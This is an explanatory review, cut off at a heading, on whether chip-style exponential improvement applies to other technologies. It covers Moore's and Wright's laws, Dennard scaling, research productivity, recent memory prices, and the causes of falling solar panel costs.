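# Whether Moore's-law-style improvement carries over from computer chips to batteries, fuel cells and vehicles

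## What the question is and how improvement is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years since 1975. It is named after Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, and the pattern held for roughly half a century. In *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described it as probably the most sustained and predictable improvement in the history of any technology. Forecasters in other fields have long used it as a model.

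That model is awkward to apply to batteries, fuel cells (devices that make electricity from hydrogen or another fuel without burning it) and vehicles. Chips handle signals, whereas batteries have to store energy, fuel cells have to convert it, and vehicles have to move a heavy object down a road. Solar panels are an intermediate case, since manufacturers make most of them from silicon, like chips, but sell them for the power they deliver.

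The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) made the broadest case that chip-like progress is normal for technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that each generation of tools helps engineers build the next, so progress accelerates. He wrote that the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", though he thought it could be measured most precisely in information technologies. Any single approach, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil expected a new one to replace it each time.

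Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more economic version of the case in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". It starts from the observation that computers have become both better and cheaper since the 1970s, according to *Ezra Klein Interviews Sam Altman on the Artificial Intelligence “Revolution”*. Altman imagined decades in which the price of everything from housing to clothing halves every two years as AI lowers the cost of labour. He was a little more cautious by 2025, when he wrote in *Three Observations* that he still expected the prices of many goods to eventually fall dramatically, but some industries to change very little and land perhaps to become much more expensive.

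Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, thinks progress in electronics has led people to expect too much of other technologies. He wrote in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that the doubling time for transistor density "is no guide to technical progress generally", and that most of the processes modern life depends on gain only 1.5 to 3% a year. Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2017, went further, arguing that exponential growth "seems to be unique to computing and information technologies". Their example was a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which they put at six doublings beyond the best cars of the day and which no path of engineering could produce.

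### Shape, rate and cause

These writers are partly talking past one another, because "transfer" from chips to other technologies can mean three different things.

Moore's-law-style improvement can mean exponential improvement at any roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, called this a generalised version of Moore's law. They tested it as a forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies and found that it worked well, with a separate rate for each technology. The rates differ greatly. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend, the cost of American nuclear electricity has risen by a factor of two or three since the industry's early decades, and the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological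 performance trends using design theory*, reported that performance also usually rises exponentially, with an exponent that varies greatly between fields.

Little in Smil's essay conflicts with this. He gives the improvement in his slow cases as percentages per year, which describes the same exponential curve with a small exponent, although one of them, the speed of intercontinental travel, rose until 1958 and then stopped rising. Taken literally, Denning and Lewis's claim does conflict with this, and Farmer and Lafond's data are evidence against their claim. They are still right on the narrower point, supported by their car example, that fuel economy cannot double many more times.

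Exponential improvement does not always continue. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus across eleven series of performance data. The group identified these by eye in data it had gathered for other purposes, so the list shows that plateaus happen but not how common they are. Plateaus are consistent with Kurzweil's account, in which each individual approach follows an S-curve (slow, then fast, then flat) and exponential improvement appears only when one S-curve succeeds another.

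Transfer can also mean that other technologies improve at or near the same rate as chips. Altman's claim of prices halving every two years is of this kind, and it is the one Smil attacks.

Carry-over can also mean that chips or software cause other technologies to improve faster than they otherwise would. Such help is usually called a spillover, which covers any knowledge, components, equipment or demand from one technology that helps another improve. Smil accepts some of this, since he credits smaller and cheaper electronic components with better light-emitting diodes and photovoltaic cells. Hard drives improved exponentially alongside chips, but Farmer and Lafond point out that their performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density, although every computer's need for storage still linked the two industries. An exponential curve for batteries would therefore not show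 that chips had helped. Showing that would require a rate of improvement that rose when the help arrived, or a comparison with a similar technology that got no help.

### Improvement over time

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, divides the common curves into three families: S-curves, exponential growth over time, and experience curves, which relate cost to production. Moore's law is in the exponential family.

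Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but eventually the chip becomes so complicated that too many copies come out faulty. In 1965 the number that minimized cost per component was about 50. It had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had doubled about every year over the previous decade and forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this revised rate.

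The general formula is

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

where Q is performance, or performance per dollar, Q0 is its value at the start, t is time in years and k is the improvement rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis the curve becomes a straight line with slope k, which is why forecasters like to plot it that way. If Q is performance per dollar, the cost of a fixed amount of performance falls as exp(−kt).

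The literature uses both k and the yearly percentage gain, which are slightly different and easy to confuse. A doubling every two years means k = 0.347 but a yearly gain of 41%, because growth compounds within the year. Farmer and Lafond give Moore's law as "about 40%", which is the yearly gain. Smil gives 46% for a doubling every 18 months, but that figure is k, and the yearly gain would be 59%. For slowly improving technologies the two numbers are nearly the same, so confusing them matters little.

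Small differences in k lead to large differences in performance after a couple of decades. Over 20 years, performance grows by a factor of about 1,480 at k = 0.365 and about 14 at k = 0.133. The faster rate is less than three times the slower one, but the resulting improvement is about a hundred times larger.

| Doubling time | k | Gain in one year | Multiple after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moore's 1965 forecast) | 0.693 | 100% | about 1,050,000 |
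| 18 months | 0.462 | 59% | about 10,300 |
| 1.9 years | 0.365 | 44% | about 1,480 |
| 2 years (Moore's 1975 revision) | 0.347 | 41% | 1,024 |
| 5.2 years | 0.133 | 14% | 14 |
| 23 years (the top of Smil's usual range) | 0.030 | 3% | 1.8 |

A technology in the fifth row is doing well by any ordinary standard, but it would still badly disappoint someone who had budgeted for the fourth row.

Kurzweil would object to a constant k. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2001. Farmer and Lafond accept that long-run studies of computing find such acceleration, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. This matters little for most other technologies, because their histories are short. Many of Farmer and Lafond's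 series have only 15 or 20 data points.

### Improvement with production

Time does not improve anything by itself, and a much older rule leaves it out. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright studied aeroplane manufacturing and found that the cost of a given design fell as a power of the number built. Basnet and Magee summarise Wright's explanation: shop-floor workers gained experience with the process, used material better and got better tools. The rule, which goes by the names Wright's law and the experience curve, is

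C = C0·P^(−w)

where C is the cost of a unit, C0 the cost of the first one, P the cumulative number produced and w a constant that differs between products. Each doubling of P multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same percentage every time. That percentage is the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−w).

At a learning rate of 20% (w = 0.322), if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. Each doubling requires as much new production as all the production before it, so early doublings take little effort but later ones may require a whole new industry.

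Wright's law and Moore's law look like rival theories, one about experience and the other about the calendar. Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that they coincide whenever production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows as P = P0·exp(rt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

C = C0·P0^(−w)·exp(−wrt)

which is an exponential fall in cost over time at the rate k = w·r. (If yearly output grows at a steady rate, cumulative output soon settles to growing at that rate too.) With a 20% learning rate and production growing 30% a year, r is ln 1.3, or 0.262, and w·r = 0.322 × 0.262 = 0.084. Cost falls by about 8% a year. A forecaster who had only the dates and prices, and another who had only the production figures and prices, would draw the same line into the future.

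Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If growth in this example drops to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by only 3% a year, while Moore's law, which extrapolates the trend over time, still predicts 8%. If growth rises to 60%, Wright's law predicts 14%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) concludes that Moore's law is more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts, and that Wright's law is the better choice when a government wants to estimate how its own policy of expanding production would affect costs.

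That advice holds only if production causes costs to fall, and the evidence for this is weaker than the popularity of experience curves suggests. Lafond and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs may cause production to grow. Companies that expect to sell a lot may invest more in research, and the research may be what lowers costs. Other researchers have found large improvements in technologies before much production had accumulated. Past forecasts do not settle the matter either. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts, but Farmer and Lafond describe the same contest as roughly a tie between Wright's law and Moore's. Lafond and colleagues explain that the two are hard to separate because doing so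 requires data in which production growth rose and fell sharply, and in most industries cumulative production has grown rather smoothly.

### A rate belongs to a measure

Researchers usually estimate improvement rates for technology domains. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) defines a domain as a body of patented inventions that achieve one function with the same knowledge and scientific principles. Lithium-ion batteries are one domain and combustion engines another. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives yearly rates for 30 domains. These rates are useful for ranking domains, but each applies to a particular measure, so readers can wrongly infer that a technology improves at a single rate.

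Even for chips, the rate of improvement depends on the quantity measured. Moore's 1975 paper compared the growth of two quantities since 1959. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold according to the annual doubling law, while the area of those chips had grown about 20-fold. Over 16 years, that is k = 0.69 for components and k = 0.19 for area. Denning and Lewis describe a sharper difference. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000. It then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz, because faster chips produced more heat than engineers could remove, but component counts kept doubling.

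The choice of measure matters at least as much for the energy technologies. A battery's improvement can be measured by its price, its production cost or its energy density, which is the energy it stores per kilogram or per litre. The usual price measure is the battery pack price, in dollars per kilowatt-hour of capacity, for a complete battery with its cells, casing and electronics. Price includes the seller's margin, so it can fall in a glut even if the technology has not improved. The rate of improvement also depends on what is counted as the product. Farmer and Lafond note that in recent years the price of solar modules fell faster than the cost of the other parts of a solar installation, so the module and the rooftop system have different rates.

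Some measures also have ceilings. Efficiency, the share of incoming energy that a device turns into useful output, cannot pass 100%, so a device already at 50% can double at most once more. Dollars per unit have no such obvious limit until they approach the cost of raw materials. Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Smil comes from this difference. Kurzweil prefers computing speed per dollar because it reflects every kind of ingenuity, from circuit design to memory. When he wrote, it was not close to any physical limit. Many of Smil's measures, such as crop yields, the efficiency of power stations and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel, have biological or thermodynamic limits.

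Moore's 1965 paper is mostly about digital circuits, where a component only has to register yes or no. Brooks compares such a signal to a pile of sand on a table, which can be halved, and halved again, and still be seen. But storing a given amount of energy takes a certain quantity of material. Moore made the same exception for capacitors and inductors, circuit parts that store energy in a volume, and expected them to "be with us for some time".

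## Computer chips: what made the rate possible and how long it lasted

A transistor on a chip is a switch. Current flows through a short channel of silicon only while there is a voltage on one terminal, the gate. Manufacturers make transistors by a process similar to printing, projecting patterns of light onto a wafer (a thin disc of silicon). Each pattern controls where the next step adds or removes material. The number of steps does not depend on how many transistors the pattern contains, so halving the area of a transistor roughly halves its cost, as long as the smaller patterns still print cleanly.

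The number of components that fit in a given area grows with the square of the printing equipment's precision, so doubling it requires shrinking length and width by only 29% each. Brooks calculated that 25 doublings yield 33.5 million times as many components but require equipment only about 5,800 times as precise. Density therefore improves at twice the rate of precision. If density doubles every two years, k is 0.35 for density and 0.17 for precision.

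### Dennard scaling

A smaller transistor also switches faster and uses less energy, if engineers change its other properties to match. Moore expected something like this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), from a team at IBM, gave the full rule. Every length in the transistor, including the thickness of its layers, is divided by a factor κ, as are the voltages, and the concentration of added impurities is multiplied by κ. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, so electrons cross a shorter channel at the same speed.

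The team tested this by building a transistor one-fifth the usual size. With the voltage and current scales adjusted by a factor of five, its measured curves closely matched those of the larger one. The main difference was that electrons moved about 10% less easily through the small device, because it contained more impurities.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) works through the consequences for κ = 1.4, the typical step from one generation of chips to the next. Each gate takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so twice as many fit on a chip of about the same size and cost. Each gate switches in 1/κ of the time, so the chip can run 40% faster. The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge that a gate and its wires need per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 1/κ³, or 36% of its former value. Power per unit of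 area is the product of four quantities:

gates per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

The new chip does κ³, or about 2.7 times, as much switching per second as the old one, and produces no more heat. If density doubles every two years, computing per watt improves at k = 0.52, three times the rate at which the printing equipment gains precision. Much of the extraordinary rate of improvement in chips came from good but less extraordinary progress in precision. Geometry doubled that rate, and Dennard's rule brought it to three times the original.

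### Why it ended

Dennard and colleagues also identified the weak point, which is that a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. The leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the steepness of that rise depends on temperature, whatever the transistor's size. At room temperature, they wrote, this behaviour "does not scale as desired". The leakage was small enough to ignore for decades, but by the mid-2000s it had grown too large, and manufacturers could no longer lower voltages in step with size.

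If voltage stays fixed, the last term in the formula becomes 1, and power per unit of area doubles with each generation. Even at a constant clock rate, it rises by 40%. The National Research Council put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, and designers had already used most of that, partly by raising clock rates faster than Dennard's rule allowed. This heat problem stopped clock speeds from rising.

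If voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ each generation, so computing per watt should rise about 1.4 times instead of 2.7 times. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC gave similar figures from practice, with gains of 2.8 times per generation while voltages were falling and about 1.3 times afterwards.

The speed of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, according to the National Research Council, but that growth slowed substantially in the early 2000s. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide among the processors. Supercomputers, which run such work, kept improving at their earlier pace for longer. Data Center Knowledge reports that the performance of the machines on the Top500 list grew by about 80% a year until 2013 and about 40% a year after that.

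Transistors kept shrinking after Dennard scaling ended. Each shrink brought less benefit than before, but Moore's law in the strict sense continued for more than another decade.

### Count, cost and performance per dollar

Forecasters use "Moore's law" for trends in the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of each transistor and computing performance per dollar. These used to improve together but no longer do.

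Transistor count has the most impressive record. It rose from 2,300 on the first microprocessors of the early 1970s to 200 billion on a modern graphics processor, according to *Neuromorphic engineering*, an article on brain-like chips. That is about 26 doublings in a little over 50 years. But manufacturers can also raise the count by making chips bigger. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) found that after an early, faster phase, the count on leading Fairchild and Intel chips doubled every 25 months, while chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, doubled only every 33 months.

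Burg and Ausubel also doubt that chip density grew at a steady exponential rate. They took the densest chip from each year between 1959 and 2013 and found that a series of six S-curves fitted better than an exponential with one change of pace, even after a statistical penalty for the extra complexity. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then barely changed for at least three. Some of this unevenness probably comes from following a single line of companies, whose product launches are less regular than the industry's progress. The slowdown since 2000 is harder to explain this way, because it also appears in other data.

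In *Moore's Law, past and future*, on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones estimated the smallest possible area of a transistor from the spacing of its gates and wires. The density this implies doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, and slightly more slowly until 2009. A new transistor shape, with the channel standing up from the surface like a fin, kept the trend going for another decade or so. Growth in density slows markedly at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's "2 nm" process, a marketing name that no longer matches any length on the chip. The industry's 2023 roadmap projects one more doubling around 2031, from stacking two transistors on top of each other, and after that only more layers, with no further shrinking.

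Cost per transistor fell about as fast as the count rose. In the OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel (2023), an investor at Warburg Pincus, writes that a single transistor sold for $1 in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them now costs under $3. The price per transistor has therefore halved about every two years for six decades. Kressel says the unit cost starts to rise at the smallest sizes, because printing them takes special ultraviolet light, repeated exposures and factories costing more than $10 billion each. This explanation is plausible, but the essay doesn't give the size of the increase. Kressel concludes that only products with large sales or very high performance needs now justify the most advanced chips.

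Performance per dollar has held up best, at least for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that it has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. The series covers only twelve quarters, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Growth was also very uneven. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But growth also averaged 49% a year over the nine years from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, which costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar.

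Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs can fall well short of them. Its measure also multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers barely raises it. Richard Jones attributes much of the improvement in Nvidia's H100 chip to better ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic, and only a fraction to Moore's law. Useful performance for AI work may therefore have grown faster than 49% a year. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 on this measure, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high profit margin.

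| Series | Period | Time to double (or halve, for cost) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Burg and Ausubel) | early 1970s to 2013 | 25 months | 0.33 |
| Transistors per square millimetre (Burg and Ausubel) | 1973 to 2013 | 33 months | 0.25 |
| Density implied by smallest transistor area (Soft Machines) | 1994 to 2002 | 2.2 years | 0.32 |
| Cost per transistor (Kressel) | 1960 to about 2020 | about 2.1 years | 0.33 |
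| Speed of a single processor (National Research Council) | mid-1980s to early 2000s | under 1.7 years | over 0.41 |
| AI-chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 0.40 |

### The research behind the curve

Keeping chip density growing exponentially took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s. They divided the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment from 1971 to 2014 by the average income of American men with degrees to get an "effective" number of researchers. They assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35% a year, so an 18-fold rise in researchers means that progress per researcher fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year.

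The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 8 when they included only spending that patents tie to semiconductors, and by a factor of 26 on their broadest definition. For Intel alone the factor was 347, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects one company's growth. Spending by early firms that the data missed would make the true factor smaller. The estimates also assume constant growth in chip density, and because that growth has slowed, the true factor would be larger.

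Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, objects to the word "harder". It argues that after 25 doublings a chip is 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling needs 25 times as many people. The objection to the word is fair, since the number of transistors added per researcher has soared. But extrapolating an exponential curve depends on percentage gains, and these now take many more researchers. At the 2014 ratio of progress to effort, the workforce of 1971 would have raised density by about 2% a year, which is within the range that Smil considers normal for technology in general.

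Companies could spend this much partly because each had a good idea of what the others would do. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, describes how Dennard's rules became a roadmap for the industry, with new generations about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years after that. Brooks gives the example of memory chips, whose capacity rose in fourfold steps. Every manufacturer knew when the market would expect the next step. Computer designers could plan a machine around parts that did not yet exist, and equipment makers had a target to meet.

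Brooks argues that this coordination locked the industry into one basic computer design, because conventional processors soon overtook any experimental machine. The main exception was graphics processors, and today's AI chips developed from them.

### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Prices of DRAM, the working memory of computers, have recently risen instead of falling. AI data centres use a great deal of it, and contract prices began to climb in the second half of 2025. They rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with a further 20% likely in the fourth, according to press reports cited by the market researcher TrendForce in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together these three increases would make memory about three times as expensive in nine months. TrendForce's own fourth-quarter forecast, in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as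 consumer demand weakens* (2026), was a little lower, at 10 to 15% for conventional DRAM.

At the rate of Moore's law, a threefold price rise cancels a little over three years of progress. Memory prices rose because buyers wanted more than the factories could supply and new factories are slow and expensive to build, not because manufacturers had become worse at making memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

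Forecasts of DRAM supply differ. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50% over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce, as quoted in Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), expects shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk reported in October that manufacturers are moving capacity from phones and PCs to servers, so the two forecasts may concern different customers. Prices will probably not fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecasts of smaller increases in every quarter of 2027, down to between 0 and 5% in the second half.

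Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar series stops at the end of 2025, so it misses most of this. AI chips need a lot of memory, and the figure for 2026 may be lower. Demand has also grown faster than the chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, buyers would have to spend roughly two-thirds more each year to buy that much computing power.

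### What another technology would need

To improve as chips did, a technology needs a physical quantity that engineers can keep shrinking without making the product less useful. Chips had one because a yes-or-no signal is still useful when it is made physically smaller. In Burg and Ausubel's data, density rose from about 20 transistors per square millimetre at the end of the first wave, in the 1960s, to about 10 million at the end of the last, so lengths shrank more than 700-fold. It also helped that, until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors made chips cheaper, faster and more efficient at once, so engineers did not have to trade one benefit for another.

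The product also has to need little material per unit, or the cost of the material soon sets a floor under the price. Each transistor uses less silicon than the one before it, and most of the cost lies in processing the wafer. (A later section takes up the general theory of how size affects cost.)

Physics does not guarantee the rate even when both conditions hold. Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies that research effort on chips had to grow by about 7% a year for more than four decades just to keep the rate constant. An industry in a similar position would need sales that grew fast enough to fund that research, and factories that could keep up with demand. Memory manufacturers could not keep up with demand in 2026.

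## Solar panels: a steady fall in cost without a steady gain in performance

A solar panel is a sheet of silicon cells under glass. Light knocks electrons loose in the silicon, and thin metal lines printed on each cell, usually silver, collect them as current. Solar manufacturers start much as chip makers do, slicing crystals of purified silicon into wafers. They sell the finished panel, or module, by the watt, based on how much power it can generate in full sunlight.

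A watt of solar panel capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, according to Farmer and Lafond. By 2013 it cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less. The price has fallen 10% a year since 1980, which halves it roughly every seven years. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, give the learning rate as about 20% since the 1970s. Solar prices therefore follow an exponential curve, as chips do, but the rate, k, is about 0.10 a year, less than a third of the rate for transistor counts.

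Prices have recently been less steady. Chinese modules sold below cost in 2024 and 2025, at $0.07 to $0.09 a watt, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Shaw's *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (2026). Prices then rose by more than 30% in about five weeks, as pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* reported in January 2026. Silver had become much more expensive, and China was about to withdraw a 9% tax rebate on exported modules. SaurEnergy's *China Gives, China Takes* dates the withdrawal to 1 April. Yicai Global's *China's Solar Panel Makers Raise Prices Before Export Tax Rebate Ends* adds that conflict in the Middle East pushed up oil and gas prices, which increased foreign demand for panels.

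By September a Chinese module cost about $0.11 a watt, an Indian one $0.14 to $0.25 and an American one $0.30 (Fazal 2026, *Solar Panel Prices 2026*). European prices rose in October after two months of falls (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*), while Chinese export prices slipped a little in November. If prices fall 10% a year, a rise from $0.08 back to $0.11 undoes about three years of progress. But part of that rise only brought prices back up to the cost of production, and the consultancy Rystad Energy expects the increases to be short-lived, partly because manufacturers are replacing silver with copper (PV Tech, *Rising Chinese module prices will be ‘short-term’, says Rystad Energy*).

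### Efficiency

In Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik's data, a typical module turned 8% of sunlight into electricity in 1980, 13% in 2001 and 15.2% in 2012. In October 2026, Chunduri's *TOP SOLAR MODULES Listing* (2026), a monthly list of the best commercial modules, had 38 products above its efficiency cut-off of 21.5%. That is a gain of roughly 2% a year, within the range Smil considers ordinary for technology in general.

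Efficiency gains also can't go on for long. Some sunlight carries too little energy to free an electron in silicon, and the rest carries more than enough and loses the surplus as heat. This limits an ordinary silicon cell to an efficiency of about 29%, so a panel at the 21.5% cut-off could improve by at most about a third, and the best panels by less. Stacking another material on the silicon raises the limit, but this can be done only once or twice.

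Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, of which a typical panel converted 80 watts to electricity in 1980 and 152 in 2012. Over the same years the cost per watt fell 27-fold, from $29.07 to $1.08 in 2015 dollars. Better efficiency accounts directly for a factor of 1.9. The remaining factor of 14 came from making the panel itself cheaper, from about $2,300 per square metre to about $160.

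### Where the savings came from

To find out why panels got cheaper, Kavlak and colleagues first wrote down what a watt costs:

C = [A·v·ρ·p + c·A + p0·(K/K0)^(−b)] / (s·A·η·y)

The numerator is the cost of one wafer's worth of panel. Its first term is the cost of silicon, which depends on the wafer's area A, the thickness of silicon used v (including silicon lost in sawing), the density ρ and the price p. The second term is the cost of all other materials, at c per unit of area. The third covers labour, electricity and equipment, which get cheaper per wafer as the plant's output K grows relative to a reference plant K0. With the paper's value of b = 0.27, a tenfold larger plant cuts these costs by 46%. The denominator is the power the wafer yields, which is the product of sunlight s (adjusted for gaps between cells), area A, efficiency η and the share y of wafers that survive production.

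They filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012. Dividing the savings among the variables is harder, because the effects multiply. For example, halving the silicon in a wafer saves less money if silicon has already halved in price. They therefore weight each variable's logarithmic change by an average size of the costs it affects. For 1980 to 2001, those averages are $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant costs, or $12.33 in total. Higher efficiency reduces all three costs. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, so it contributed 12.33 × ln(13/8), or about $6 of the $25 fall.

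| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column mostly describes the first period, since $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. In percentage terms, cost fell faster after 2001 (k = 0.12) than before (k = 0.09). The largest cause after 2001 was plant size. A typical plant made 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. No single cause dominated over the whole period, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest that having several causes may explain why the decline was so steady.

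Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these causes into broader ones. Research and development accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22%, and learning by doing, defined narrowly as improvement through repeating routine work, for 7%. These shares depend on judgement. For instance, they assigned all of the efficiency gain to research and split the savings on non-silicon materials evenly between research and scale. The ranking did not change when they tried other assignments.

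Practice on the factory floor explains only 7% of the cost decline, which adds to the doubt about Wright's law and whether production itself lowers costs. But growing sales also paid for bigger plants and companies' own research, and government policies that expanded the market drove much of that growth. If private companies produced half the research gains, such policies account for about 60% of the cost decline. If private research contributed nothing, which the study describes as unlikely, the policies still account for about a third.

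Martin Green, who has worked on solar cells for decades, objected in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) that the method leaves out the chance meetings of people and events without which panels would probably still be expensive. This seems right, and it applies to any cost equation, which can show that bigger plants saved money but can't show why anyone was willing to build them.

### What solar took from the chip industry

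For decades, until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly bought wafers that chip makers had rejected, since panels don't need silicon as pure as chips do. These rejects were enough only while the solar industry was small. Chip makers used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon before 2000, but solar manufacturers overtook them around 2006, and silicon prices surged until producers had built more capacity. By 2012, about 90% of purified silicon went into solar cells.

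The chip industry's techniques remained useful to solar manufacturers for longer than its leftover materials did. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) traces 81 innovations that have affected the cost of solar systems since 1970. Several important ones for modules came from chip manufacturing, including a way to grow large single crystals by pulling a seed out of molten silicon, and the furnaces and coating methods used to turn wafers into cells. Most needed adapting. For example, solar companies took the screen-printing of metal contacts from electronic circuits, but most existing silver pastes did not suit a silicon surface, so researchers had to develop new ones.

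Wire saws, which cut many thin wafers at once and waste less silicon, replaced an older circular saw in the 1980s. Using 1980 figures in its cost equation, the same study estimates that the switch would lower the cost of a watt from $29 to $24, mostly by saving silicon. The actual savings came more slowly because the wires and cutting fluids cost more than the old method's supplies until the mid-1990s.

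The 2018 paper gives 23% as a rough upper bound on the share of the total cost decline that came from outside the solar industry. This is the sum of the shares for silicon price, wafer area and other plant costs. It leaves out the saving in silicon use, although the saws behind part of that saving came from other industries. Counting all of it would raise the bound to 37%. On the other hand, solar companies did some of the work on wafer size themselves, and the chip industry was not responsible for all of the fall in silicon prices. Either way, the spillover was large, but most of the decline came from other sources.

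Solar cells have not improved at the rate of computer chips. Halving a transistor's area lets a chip maker sell twice as many from the same wafer, but halving a solar cell's area halves the watts a manufacturer can sell, because the sunlight on each square metre is fixed. Solar wafers grew from 90 square centimetres in 1980 to 243 in 2012. Only their thickness could shrink, and it fell from 500 to 180 micrometres. Thinner wafers and less sawing waste cut silicon use per unit of area about sixfold, while the lengths on a chip have shrunk more than 700-fold.

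Making wafers thinner also soon stops saving much money. Silicon made up 37% of a panel's cost in 1980 and 14% in 2012, when other materials such as glass, frames and metal pastes made up half. A panel needs these other materials in proportion to its area, whatever the cell's design.

### A 2015 forecast

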